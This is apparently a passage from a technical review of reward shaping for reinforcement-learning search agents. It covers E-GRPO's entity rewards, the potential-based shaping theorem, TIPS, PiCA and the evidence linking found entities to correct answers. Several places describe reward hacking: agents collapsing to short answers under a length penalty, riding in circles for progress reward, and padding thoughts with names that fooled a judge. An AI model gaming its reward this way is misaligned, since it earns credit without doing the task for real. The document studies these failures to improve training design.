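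Yu found the same pattern in mathematics, using a reward of 1 for a right answer minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward. Over 40 training steps, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% across four runs. Accuracy reached 75% when Yu discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. Yu based the test on a real incident, in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

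Neither result implies that an entity reward will ruin an agent. Wang's training code compared up to 200 steps at a time, which allowed advantages of 5 to 9, whereas no advantage in a group of eight rollouts can exceed 2.65. Yu saw no collapse in single runs that rewarded longer or better-formatted wrong answers, probably because neither habit stops the model from giving an answer. Mentioning more names is more like those habits than like giving up early. But because $\alpha$ cancels, keeping it small offers no protection on hard questions, where a designer might most want it.

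Trainers can restore the role of $\alpha$ by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The near-miss in the all-wrong *Revenant* group would then have an advantage of 0.19, against 0.64 for the right answer in the mixed group. Omitting the division also prevented collapse in Yu's tests, but it may slow convergence. Ge (2026) proves in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that under mild conditions the division speeds up convergence, because it adapts the size of the update to each question. In Ge's experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

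### The shaping theorem

Even without group normalisation, an added reward can change which behaviour scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For a search agent, the state is everything in its context so far, and the potential could measure its progress towards the answer. The added reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

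$$
F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),
$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that any policy (any rule for choosing the next action) that is best with this added reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

A short proof covers the case that matters here, in which an episode ends after $T$ steps and $\gamma = 1$. The added rewards form a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate potentials cancel:

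$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question. If every final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the total reward of every rollout for that question by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so it can't change which policy has the highest average reward.

Because the final potential is zero, the agent loses whatever shaping reward it has accumulated by the end of the episode. Without this subtraction, an agent can keep collecting reward for progress that never completes the task. In a well-known early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. Ng and colleagues traced several such failures to added rewards that were not potential-based, and proved that any reward of this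 kind may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the task.

If the potential for the *Revenant* question is 0.15 for each intermediate entity found, an agent earns 0.15 for finding DiCaprio and another 0.15 for *Titanic*, then loses 0.30 when it gives its final answer. A successful rollout totals 1 and a near-miss totals 0, as with outcome-only reward. Under E-GRPO, the near-miss keeps its 0.30, so the theorem does not cover the method.

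A worked example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ and has an average match rate of $m$ when it is wrong. Ignoring group normalisation, its expected reward is

$$
J = p + (1-p)\,\alpha m.
$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, an agent that is right 30% of the time and matches 20% of the entities when it fails scores $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.342$. An agent that is right 25% of the time but matches 90% of the entities when it fails scores $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.4525$. The less accurate agent scores about 0.11 higher. For the first agent, raising the match rate by ten percentage points increases the score about as much as raising accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

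The possible loss shrinks as agents become more accurate. If some policy is right with probability $p^*$, the policy with the highest expected reward must be right with probability at least

$$
\frac{p^* - \alpha}{1 - \alpha},
$$

because even perfect matching on every failure earns only $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $p^* = 0.9$, the bound is 86%. With $p^* = 0.3$ it is zero, so it guarantees nothing on the hard questions for which researchers designed entity rewards.

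Harm requires a trade-off, though. If finding more entities always led to more right answers, the two objectives would favour the same policy. Padding thoughts with candidate names would break that link because it raises $m$ without raising $p$.

### Two methods built on the theorem

A potential-based reward has no effect in standard GRPO if the trainer sums it over each rollout. All rollouts in a group start from the same question, so each sum is the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Two methods published in 2026 therefore reward individual turns and use PPO, which estimates the value of each state with a second network.

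In *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the potential is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the agent assigns to the reference answer, given everything so far. The trainer computes it after each search, and the turn's reward is the change in this number, multiplied by $\alpha$. If a search raises the probability of "James Cameron" from 0.02 to 0.5, the reward is $\alpha \ln 25$, or about 3.2α. A search that makes the right answer less likely gets a negative reward. The method needs only the reference answer, not a list of entities, and scoring the turns adds about 12% to the computation. The trainer refreshes the frozen copy periodically as the agent improves.

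*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to entity-level reward. Liu, Niu and colleagues had a language model label about 60,000 rollouts, marking the steps that asked a necessary sub-question and obtained its answer. In the *Revenant* example, these would be the steps that identify DiCaprio and *Titanic*. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to predict the probability of eventual success after each step, with extra training to make this probability rise at the marked steps. The potential is the logarithm of the predicted probability, so a step that doubles it earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ before scaling. The rewards depend on the whole history, so the same search can earn less if it adds nothing to what the agent already knows.

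Both teams reported gains over PPO with outcome-only reward. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Agent's parameters | Outcome-only PPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS | 3 billion | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| TIPS | 7 billion | 37.3 | 41.7 |
| PiCA | 3 billion | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| PiCA | 7 billion | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| PiCA, up to ten searches | 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.5 |

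(The first two PiCA baselines follow from the percentage gains that Liu and colleagues report. The figures in the last row are averages of their seven separate scores.)

The gains from TIPS were largest on multi-hop questions, as one would expect if they come from crediting intermediate steps. The 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 32.9 to 43.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 8.9 to 17.1 on MuSiQue, but only from 42.0 to 43.4 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search-engine queries that mostly need one hop. Part of the advantage came from stability, because the outcome-only PPO agent got worse late in training. PiCA's gain was smaller when the agent could search up to ten times and the outcome-only baseline was stronger. Its gain was slight on the live web, where it scored 20.4 on GAIA against 18.5 for an outcome-only Search-R1 agent and matched that agent on a web-navigation benchmark.

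PiCA also used information that its outcome-only baseline lacked, because its reward model learned from labelled sub-questions and sub-answers. Its results support adding this information through step rewards, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from the potential-based form.

### How much of the guarantee survives

Taken strictly, the theorem can't explain why these methods help. Under their PPO settings, a potential-based reward shifts the total future reward from every token in a turn by $-\alpha\Phi$ of the state before that turn. An exact value network would shift its estimates by the same amount, so the advantages wouldn't change. Any benefit must come from the value network's errors, from less noisy training, or from rewards that depart from the exact potential-based form.

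The proof for TIPS requires a final potential of zero. Rollouts end with different probabilities for the right answer, so subtracting a constant can't make the final potential zero for all of them, contrary to what Xie and colleagues write. Their printed pseudocode takes the difference in potential between successive turns but never subtracts the potential that remains at the end. If the training code does the same, a near-miss that retrieved the right evidence keeps some credit for it, much as in E-GRPO.

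PiCA departs further by subtracting a penalty from the third search onwards. The penalty can grow with each additional search, and is meant to stop the agent from collecting step rewards by searching endlessly. PiCA's settings also list a baseline of 0.55 for step rewards. If the trainer subtracts this from every step's reward, as the name suggests, a rollout's total reward depends on how many searches it made. When trained with the search penalty but without the learned step rewards, the agent shortened its responses and its performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

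Clipping causes a similar problem. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score an agent's progress on a graph of task requirements and reward each change in the score, usually clipped to between -0.3 and +0.3. If an agent gains 0.3 on each of three steps and then loses all 0.9 at once, the true changes sum to zero but the clipped ones sum to +0.6, so the agent is rewarded despite making no net progress. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that discounting and group normalisation can also break the telescoping sum, and they claim no guarantee for the reward they actually use.

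Wang's household agents show how badly normalisation can interfere. Their prediction bonus was also a difference between successive scores, although the theorem didn't strictly apply because the score depended on the agent's own predictions. Over a whole episode, the bonus could add or subtract at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. But the normalisation divided each step's reward by the spread of rewards across steps, and that spread stayed large enough to drive the update even though the total bonus was tiny.

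The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, not the one an agent reaches after a few hundred updates. Any potential, even a useless one, preserves the optimum, but the choice of potential strongly affected TIPS's accuracy. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of their 7-billion-parameter agent with a different 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 29.0%, below the 37.3% of outcome-only training. Larger shaping rewards also removed most of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter agent and made a 4-billion-parameter agent slightly worse than its outcome-only baseline.

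One variant of TIPS comes close to testing a bonus the agent keeps. It rewarded a turn only when the probability of the right answer reached a new high, and it never took credit back when that probability fell. Xie and colleagues argue that this variant also preserves the best policy, but their proof treats the highest probability reached as fixed, when it depends on what the agent does. The variant scored 35.2%, compared with 40.9% for standard TIPS in the same comparison and 37.3% for outcome-only training. They attribute the drop to the lost penalties for misleading searches, which would hurt learning whether or not the best policy had changed.

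## Whether runs that find the entities answer correctly more often

Entity-level reward is based on the assumption that a rollout that finds more of the intermediate entities has come closer to the right answer. Three teams that proposed such rewards checked this on recorded rollouts, and each found that those with more of the evidence were more often right. The comparisons differ in how well they rule out other explanations, and none establishes whether rewarding an agent for finding entities makes it answer better.

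### Comparing rollouts of one question

Zhao and colleagues ran an existing 7-billion-parameter agent, WebSailor-7B, eight times on each question in a sample from SailorFog-QA. For each question, they compared the average number of listed entities that right and wrong rollouts named in their thoughts. Suppose three rollouts on the *Revenant* question were right and named 2, 2 and 1 entities, while five were wrong and named 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The averages would be 1.67 and 0.6, so this question would support the assumption. Right rollouts had the higher average on 1,939 questions and the lower one on 487, a ratio of about four to one.

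Because both averages come from the same question, neither its difficulty nor the length of its entity list can explain the difference. Across different questions, matches and right answers would go together even if neither affected the other, because easy questions tend to produce more of both. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that answers improved as agents retrieved more of the required evidence, but they warn that the questions differ from one level of evidence to the next.

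The four-to-one count shows which average was higher but not by how much, so a gap of a fifth of an entity counts the same as a gap of three entities.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted each rollout's match rate divided by the best rate in its group. Correct rollouts clustered at 1. Wrong rollouts had a large peak at 0 and a second cluster in the middle and upper range, which the team interprets as near-misses. The division exaggerates this second cluster, because a wrong rollout that names only one of a question's ten entities still gets a normalised rate of 1 if no other rollout in its group names more.

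Near-misses are common among stronger agents too. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each of its 830 questions, human annotators had marked the relevant documents, including the "gold" documents that are sufficient to derive the answer. Depending on the agent, 36% to 52% of wrong or unfinished rollouts had retrieved a gold document. At least a third of the other failures had retrieved a relevant document.

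Liu, Zhu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, against 2.2% for the rest. Where agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. This makes it less likely that correct rollouts find the evidence more often merely because they are longer and have more chances to find it.

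This comparison is between different agents on the same question, and a stronger agent may be better both at finding documents and at reading them. A gold document is also closer to the answer than an intermediate entity is. For the *Revenant* question, it would be a page naming James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, so an agent that never finds such a page has little chance of answering correctly. The figures are much weaker evidence about the value of finding an intermediate entity such as DiCaprio.

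### Measures that include the answer

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, measured the entities' distance from the answer instead of counting names. For each question, they built a graph linking the entities to one another and to the answer. An entity's distance is the smallest number of links between it and the answer. If the answer is James Cameron, *Titanic* is one link away and DiCaprio is two. For each step, they took the distance of the closest entity the agent had retrieved or named so far and averaged it separately over right and wrong rollouts.

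| Step | Right rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.836 | 2.819 |
| 2 | 1.166 | 2.447 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 2.560 |
| 6 | 0.177 | 3.343 |
| 7 | 0.137 | 4.193 |
| 8 | 0.117 | 3.421 |

By step 6 the gap is more than three links. But a distance of zero means the agent has reached the answer itself. Since distances are whole numbers, an average of 0.177 implies that at least 82% of the right rollouts in that average had already retrieved or named the answer. Right rollouts are expected to come across the right answer more often than wrong ones, so the gap is weak evidence about intermediate entities.

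The widening of the gap is also misleading. A rollout's best distance so far can only stay the same or shrink, yet the average for wrong rollouts rises from 2.447 at step 2 to 4.193 at step 7, so the average must cover different rollouts at different steps. Shorter rollouts probably end and drop out, leaving those that are furthest from the answer or that face the longest chains. This affects step 1 least, and the gap there is about one link. Even that gap may partly reflect differences between questions, because Liu, Feng and colleagues didn't compare rollouts of the same question. A short chain puts the agent near the answer from the start and is probably easier to complete.

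They also report a correlation of 0.334 between a step's score and whether the final answer was right, which means the score accounts for about 11% of the variation in correctness. Each new entity adds to the score, and entities closer to the answer add more. The answer itself adds the most, so some of the correlation again comes from finding the answer. The reported p-value, below $10^{-179}$, appears to have been calculated as if every step were an independent observation, although all the steps in a rollout share one outcome.

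This problem affects the entity match rate less. In the polar question, for instance, the entity list leaves out the answer, Karl Weyprecht. But two of the three matches in the successful rollout came after the agent had found its answer, so they can't have led it there. The agent named "Tegetthoff" early and then settled on Weyprecht. It wrote "International Polar Year" and the full name of the medal only afterwards, while checking his record and summing up the case. If this order is typical, part of the four-to-one ratio arises because agents that have the right answer go on to name the entities that confirm it.

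### Naming entities and connecting them

*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished finding entities from establishing how they are related. It sorted rollouts by the strongest evidence in the pages cited in the final response. A rollout reached the entity level if it correctly identified at least one hidden entity and cited a page that supported it. It reached the relation level if the cited pages also supported a fact linking two entities, such as DiCaprio's starring role in *Titanic*.

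| Strongest evidence cited | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Entities only | 30.8% |
| At least one verified relation | 69.1% |

Rollouts that found only the entities were correct 12.8 points more often than those with no evidence. Rollouts that also verified a relation were correct another 38.3 points more often. Finding entities is therefore a weaker sign of success than verifying how they connect. E-GRPO relies on this weaker sign and applies a looser standard, counting an entity named in the agent's thoughts even if no page supports it.

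The true difference is probably smaller than 38 points. Verifying a relation requires finding both of its entities, so rollouts at the top level may also have found more entities. The answer also counts as a hidden entity. Of the questions that Xu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, 40% have only one hidden entity, and in their example of this type it is the answer. An agent can't verify a relation on such a question without identifying the answer, so reaching the top level nearly guarantees success. The team did not compare rollouts of the same question, so easy questions may be over-represented at the top level. They also give no sample size for the three percentages.

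Their training records are consistent with this. The share of entities that agents identified and supported rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share of verified relations continued to differ between a stronger training method and a weaker one. Once most rollouts find the entities, a reward for finding them does little to distinguish one rollout from another.

A well-organised search can still support the wrong answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) audited 100 rollouts in which a score for the structure of the evidence disagreed with the correctness of the answer. In one high-scoring failure, the agent linked the clues to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without support, then kept collecting facts about them even though some contradicted the question. Conversely, in a case study in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent gave the correct title of an essay after asserting,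 with no recorded search to support it, that a historian had given the seven talks the question required. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how common either kind of mismatch is.

Xu and colleagues also counted the steps that produced target evidence. These made up 16.5% of steps in correct rollouts and 7.0% in incorrect ones, so they were more than twice as common in correct rollouts but a small minority in both. A reward shared by every step of a rollout therefore goes mostly to steps that produced no target evidence.

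The count is strict because a step is productive only if it was the first to bring up a page that the final response cites. A search that ruled out a wrong candidate counts as unproductive. So does one that found a useful page the agent never cited, which probably happens more often when the answer is wrong. Still, Liu, Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by counting every newly retrieved relevant document, cited or not. Across their six agents, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches, together with any page visits that followed, added no new evidence.

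### From a correlation to a reward

A better test of cause is to change what an agent finds and see whether its answers improve. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using two agents of 30 and 35 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus. They first put a wrong answer into the conversation, usually one the model had given without searching. They then let each search return 20 results instead of five. Recall of gold documents in the search results rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the agents didn't open those documents more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

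Putting a decisive passage into the agent's context had a much larger effect. Compared with a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for one agent and 22.4 for the other, on about 25 questions each. Similarly, when Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant documents and no search tool, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the six agents that searched for themselves averaged 59.5%.

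Evidence therefore helps an agent answer, but a measure of evidence can rise without the agent reading any more of it. This supports counting names in the agent's thoughts and ignoring search results, as E-GRPO does, since a name in a thought has at least reached the agent's reasoning. Neither experiment tests how much finding an intermediate entity helps. A researcher could test this by telling an agent that the actor is DiCaprio and measuring how much more often it reaches James Cameron.

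Zhao and colleagues' four-to-one comparison was between right and wrong rollouts, but E-GRPO gives the entity reward only to wrong ones. In training, the match rate therefore ranks wrong rollouts against each other, a use the comparison didn't test. Even if right rollouts name more entities than wrong ones, a wrong rollout that names two entities may not be a better example to learn from than a wrong rollout that names one.

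The evidence is thinnest for questions the agent never solves. The comparison needed at least one right and one wrong rollout per question, so it excluded all-wrong groups, but those are the groups in which E-GRPO trains on entity matches alone. Researchers could restart the agent many times from the middle of failed rollouts and check whether it succeeds more often when the original rollout had found more entities by that point. Doing this throughout training would be the kind of tree search that Zhao and colleagues rejected as requiring too much computation, but a single check on a sample would require far less.

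The match rate and accuracy also rose together as the 30-billion-parameter agent trained, which is further evidence of a link. But the same happened under outcome-only reward, which gave no reward for matches. In that run the match rate rose as a by-product of learning to answer, and any two quantities that improve during training will appear to be linked.

A correlation measured before training can also weaken once the measure is used as a reward. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at the *Revenant* question. Twenty are right, and all of these name both entities. Of the 80 wrong attempts, 20 also name both, so half of the attempts that name both are right. If training then teaches the agent to name both entities in 30 more of the wrong attempts, without changing any answers, 70 attempts name both and only 29% of them are right. The padding that fooled Zhao and colleagues' language-model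 judge is a real example of this.

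## The experiments of the teams that proposed entity rewards

To test an entity reward directly, Zhao and colleagues trained three pairs of agents that differed only in their reward. In each pair, the E-GRPO agent scored 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points higher on average than the outcome-only agent. Two other teams reported larger gains from related rewards, but much of those gains may come from how the agents worded their answers or how the teams scored them.

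### The E-GRPO training runs

Zhao and colleagues trained two open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach both models to imitate 11,000 worked examples from SailorFog-QA. They then ran reinforcement learning for about five passes over 1,000 questions, with 64 questions per update and eight rollouts per question, for a total of about 80 updates.

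The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model twice. In the local setting, the model searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2024 and trained on ASearcher questions. In the web setting, it searched the live web with Google Search and trained on SailorFog-QA questions. The team trained the larger model only in the web setting.

Each E-GRPO agent had an outcome-only control with the same starting model, questions and settings. This is a better comparison than most in the field, but the team reports no repeat runs. The scores of Jayadas and colleagues' small search agents varied by about one to six points between random seeds, so a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence that one reward is better.

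### Multi-hop questions

The table gives the percentage of questions that the locally trained 7-billion-parameter agents answered correctly. The last three datasets consist mostly of single-hop questions.

| Benchmark | Local: outcome-only | Local: E-GRPO | Live web: outcome-only | Live web: E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 75.1 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
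| Bamboogle | 74.4 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| MuSiQue | 31.2 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Natural Questions | 51.5 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| TriviaQA | 82.0 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| PopQA | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Average | 61.4 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

In the local setting, E-GRPO was ahead on every multi-hop set. The team tested 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. With samples this size, two equally good agents will often differ by about two points by chance. The gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA are roughly twice that difference, but the gain on MuSiQue is small enough to be chance. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the four-point gain there amounts to five more correct answers.

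The same agents then repeated the test with the live web instead of the Wikipedia copy. This time there was no difference on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the average gap shrank from 2.8 points to about 1.5, perhaps because a better search engine makes up for weaker searching.

In the local experiments, E-GRPO gained 4.3 points on the single-hop Natural Questions, about as much as on the multi-hop sets, which is odd if it works by crediting intermediate hops. The agent may have learned something more general, such as writing down what it reads. Zhao and colleagues describe failures in which an agent finds the fact it was looking for on a page, then starts reasoning about something else. They suggest that E-GRPO makes these failures rarer because it rewards the agent for writing the names it finds into its thoughts, but they don't count how often the failures happen under either reward.

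The outcome-only control was also weak. It raised the local average only from the fine-tuned starting model's 60.2 to 61.4, and it lowered the HotpotQA score from 66.7 to 65.1. E-GRPO's gain on HotpotQA is 3.9 points over the control but 2.3 over the starting model. Outcome-only training with more questions or better settings might have closed some of the gap with E-GRPO.

### Deep-research benchmarks

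For the harder benchmarks, the team tested the agents trained on the web, with three attempts at each question. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@3 is the share of questions the agent answered correctly in at least one of the three attempts. Each cell shows Pass@1, then Pass@3, as percentages.

| Benchmark | 7B: outcome-only | 7B: E-GRPO | 30B: outcome-only | 30B: E-GRPO |
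|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 / 44.7 | 36.9 / 51.5 | 47.6 / 62.1 | 48.5 / 65.1 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 / 11.7 | 9.3 / 16.1 | 12.3 / 18.9 | 12.9 / 21.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 / 31.5 | 18.1 / 32.1 | 25.7 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 41.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 / 56.0 | 42.0 / 59.0 | 45.3 / 65.0 | 46.7 / 66.0 |

The smaller agent's improvement on BrowseComp is the clearest result, since three points on 1,266 questions is about 38 more correct answers. The larger agent gained only 0.6 points on BrowseComp, or about eight questions. Its GAIA score rose from 47.6 to 48.5, which is one more correct answer out of 103 questions.

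All eight differences in Pass@1 favour E-GRPO, but they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because they come from only two pairs of training runs and one lucky run would raise all four of its scores. The gains averaged 2.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. The two models also differ in generation and architecture, so we can't tell from these results whether the benefit shrinks as models get larger.

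### The weight on entities

Zhao and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the maximum reward for a wrong answer, in experiments with the 7-billion-parameter web agent. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives outcome-only reward.

| $\alpha$ | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| 0.1 | 35.3 | 7.2 | 17.9 | 41.7 |
| 0.3 | 36.9 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 42.0 |
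| 0.5 | 34.0 | 6.3 | 15.1 | 38.3 |

Accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 0.3$ on all four benchmarks. At $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy was lower than with outcome-only training on two of them, equal on BrowseComp and slightly higher on GAIA. The team attributes this to a large bonus distracting the agent from answering correctly. The *Revenant* group shows how this could happen. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the near-miss's advantage from −0.16 to +0.17, so the update reinforces its wrong answer.

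The team describes no separate validation set, so it seems to have compared the three weights on the same benchmarks it used for the main results. Picking the best weight this way inflates the smaller web agent's results. The team used 0.3 for the larger agent without testing other weights on it, so that agent's smaller gains are a less biased estimate of the entity reward's effect.

Since $\alpha$ cancels in groups where every answer is wrong, any real effect of changing it must come from mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. Most groups were probably mixed, at least for the larger agent, whose accuracy on its training questions was roughly 45% to 65%. These experiments therefore did little to test the argument that entity rewards let the agent learn from questions it never solves.

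In another run, the larger agent's $\alpha$ fell steadily from 0.3 to zero over the first 60 of 80 updates. The agent scored 48.2 on GAIA, 12.8 on BrowseComp, 26.2 on BrowseComp-ZH and 47.3 on xbench-DeepSearch, all within 0.6 points of its scores with the fixed weight. In all-wrong groups, though, the entity reward kept its full effect until $\alpha$ reached zero.

The team also extended the main comparison for the larger model to 120 updates. E-GRPO stayed ahead in accuracy on the training questions as both curves levelled off, but the team gives no benchmark scores for the longer runs.

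### Tool calls and exploration

The larger E-GRPO agent made fewer tool calls than its control during training, but both averaged between about 11 and 13 per rollout, so the difference was at most about two calls. Zhao and colleagues credit the entity reward with guiding the agent towards more direct searches. Higher accuracy could also lead to fewer calls, because correct rollouts tend to be shorter.

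The E-GRPO team makes a stronger claim about Pass@3, arguing that outcome-only reward refines strategies that already work, while entity reward encourages the agent to explore promising but incomplete ones and so build up a more diverse set of solutions. Pass@3 rose by more than Pass@1 in six of the eight comparisons. On GAIA, the smaller agent's Pass@3 was 44.7% after fine-tuning and stayed there after outcome-only training, while E-GRPO raised it to 51.5%, a difference of seven questions.

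But Pass@3 can rise more than Pass@1 even if the agent learns no new strategies. Suppose an agent solves a question in 10% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is then 27%. If the same strategy becomes slightly more reliable and works in 13% of attempts, that chance rises to 34%, so Pass@1 gains three points and Pass@3 gains seven. Greater reliability is therefore enough to explain the smaller agent's gains on BrowseComp, which were 3.0 points in Pass@1 and 4.4 in Pass@3.

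The larger agent's results are harder to explain this way. On three benchmarks, its Pass@3 rose more than three times as much as its Pass@1, which can't happen if the agent merely becomes more likely to answer each question correctly. It would happen if the agent spread its successes over more questions, as the team's account predicts. However, the ratio on GAIA compares a gain of three questions with a gain of one, and chance could easily produce it. Counting the distinct searches each agent tries would test the account directly, but the team doesn't report that count.

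Experiments on other agents give mixed support. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compares outcome-only reward with rewards for individual steps in agents that analyse data. Under outcome-only reward, entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates, and Pass@3 didn't increase. With step rewards, entropy stayed around 0.18 and Pass@3 rose. This fits the claim, although the step rewards weren't based on entities.

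Search agents trained without such help don't always narrow their search. The agents in *KARL* (2026) retrieved a wider range of documents after reinforcement learning, even though the training objective didn't directly reward variety. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 HotpotQA questions whose second search depends on the first. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Zhao and colleagues. Before training, the model solved 77 questions at least once. After outcome-only GRPO it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The gain could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign of narrowing. A shortened run with a bonus for retrieving new combinations of pages did no better.

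### Rewarding retrieved documents: DynaSearcher

*DynaSearcher* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared three months before E-GRPO, combined a knowledge graph with a reward for useful searches and a penalty for unnecessary ones. Its agent searches Wikipedia and Wikidata5M, a graph of more than 4 million entities. Each query names the entities and relations it concerns, such as the entity "Avatar" and the relation "director".

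The reward itself counts documents. Each training question comes with a list of supporting passages, and recall is the share of them that the agent's searches retrieve. If the agent searches $t$ times on a question with $i$ hops, the added reward is

$$
r_{\text{gain}} = 0.5\,\bigl(r_{\text{recall}} - r_{\text{penalty}}\bigr), \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = \max\bigl(-0.2,\ 1 - 0.9^{\,t-i}\bigr).
$$

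An agent that retrieves two of the three supporting passages for the *Revenant* question in three searches gains 0.33. If it takes five searches, the penalty is 0.19 and the gain falls to 0.24. An agent that uses fewer searches than the question has hops earns a small bonus. Unlike E-GRPO's bonus, the gain applies to both right and wrong answers.

The 7-billion-parameter DynaSearcher averaged a word-overlap F1 of 58.7 on four multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 54.4 for ReSearch and 53.2 for Search-R1. Those two agents were trained on different questions and had no knowledge graph, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. An ablation that adds one component at a time comes closer to isolating it. In the results below, "contains" is the percentage of answers that include the reference answer, and "exact" is the percentage that match it exactly.

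| Version | Familiar datasets: contains | Familiar: exact | New datasets: contains | New: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, outcome reward | 52.3 | 40.9 | 30.3 | 25.0 |
| Plus knowledge-graph prompt | 54.1 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Plus knowledge-graph search | 57.1 | 38.0 | 33.6 | 24.7 |
| Plus gain and penalty rewards | 59.2 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 30.0 |

The new rewards raised exact match by 8.8 points on the familiar datasets and 5.3 on the new ones, but containment by only 2.1 and 0.4. An answer that includes extra words around the right name counts under containment but not under exact match. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing extra words, and there is little sign that the agent found more correct answers. Hao and colleagues describe this last step as optimising the original outcome reward, so they may have changed how they scored answers in training at the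 same time.

### Rewarding a reference path: Search-P1

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, reward steps of reasoning instead of names. Before training, a stronger language model wrote a reference path for each of 90,000 questions. For the *Revenant* question, the path might be to find the Oscar winner, then his 1997 film, then its director. A judging model counts how many of these steps the agent completed, in any order. The path score is

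$$
S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{n_{\text{reference}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{n_{\text{actions}}},
$$

where the second factor discourages needless searches. A near-miss that completes two of three steps in three searches scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.44$. The agent also writes its own plan at the start and gets a second score for carrying it out, and the higher of the two scores counts.

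The path score makes up 30% of the reward, the final answer 60% and format 10%. A wrong answer can still earn part of the 60%, depending on how close it is and how sound the reasoning was. Failed rollouts can therefore earn credit through both the path score and the answer score, and a right answer earns less if the path to it was poor.

Xia and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter agent averages 47.3% accuracy over seven datasets, against 39.6% for Search-R1. With 3 billion parameters, the figures are 41.5% and 33.6%. They state that the agents differ only in their reward, but the scoring also appears to differ. They count an answer as right if the response contains the reference answer, but their Search-R1 figures are identical, on all seven datasets and at both sizes, to the exact-match scores that Search-R1's developers published.

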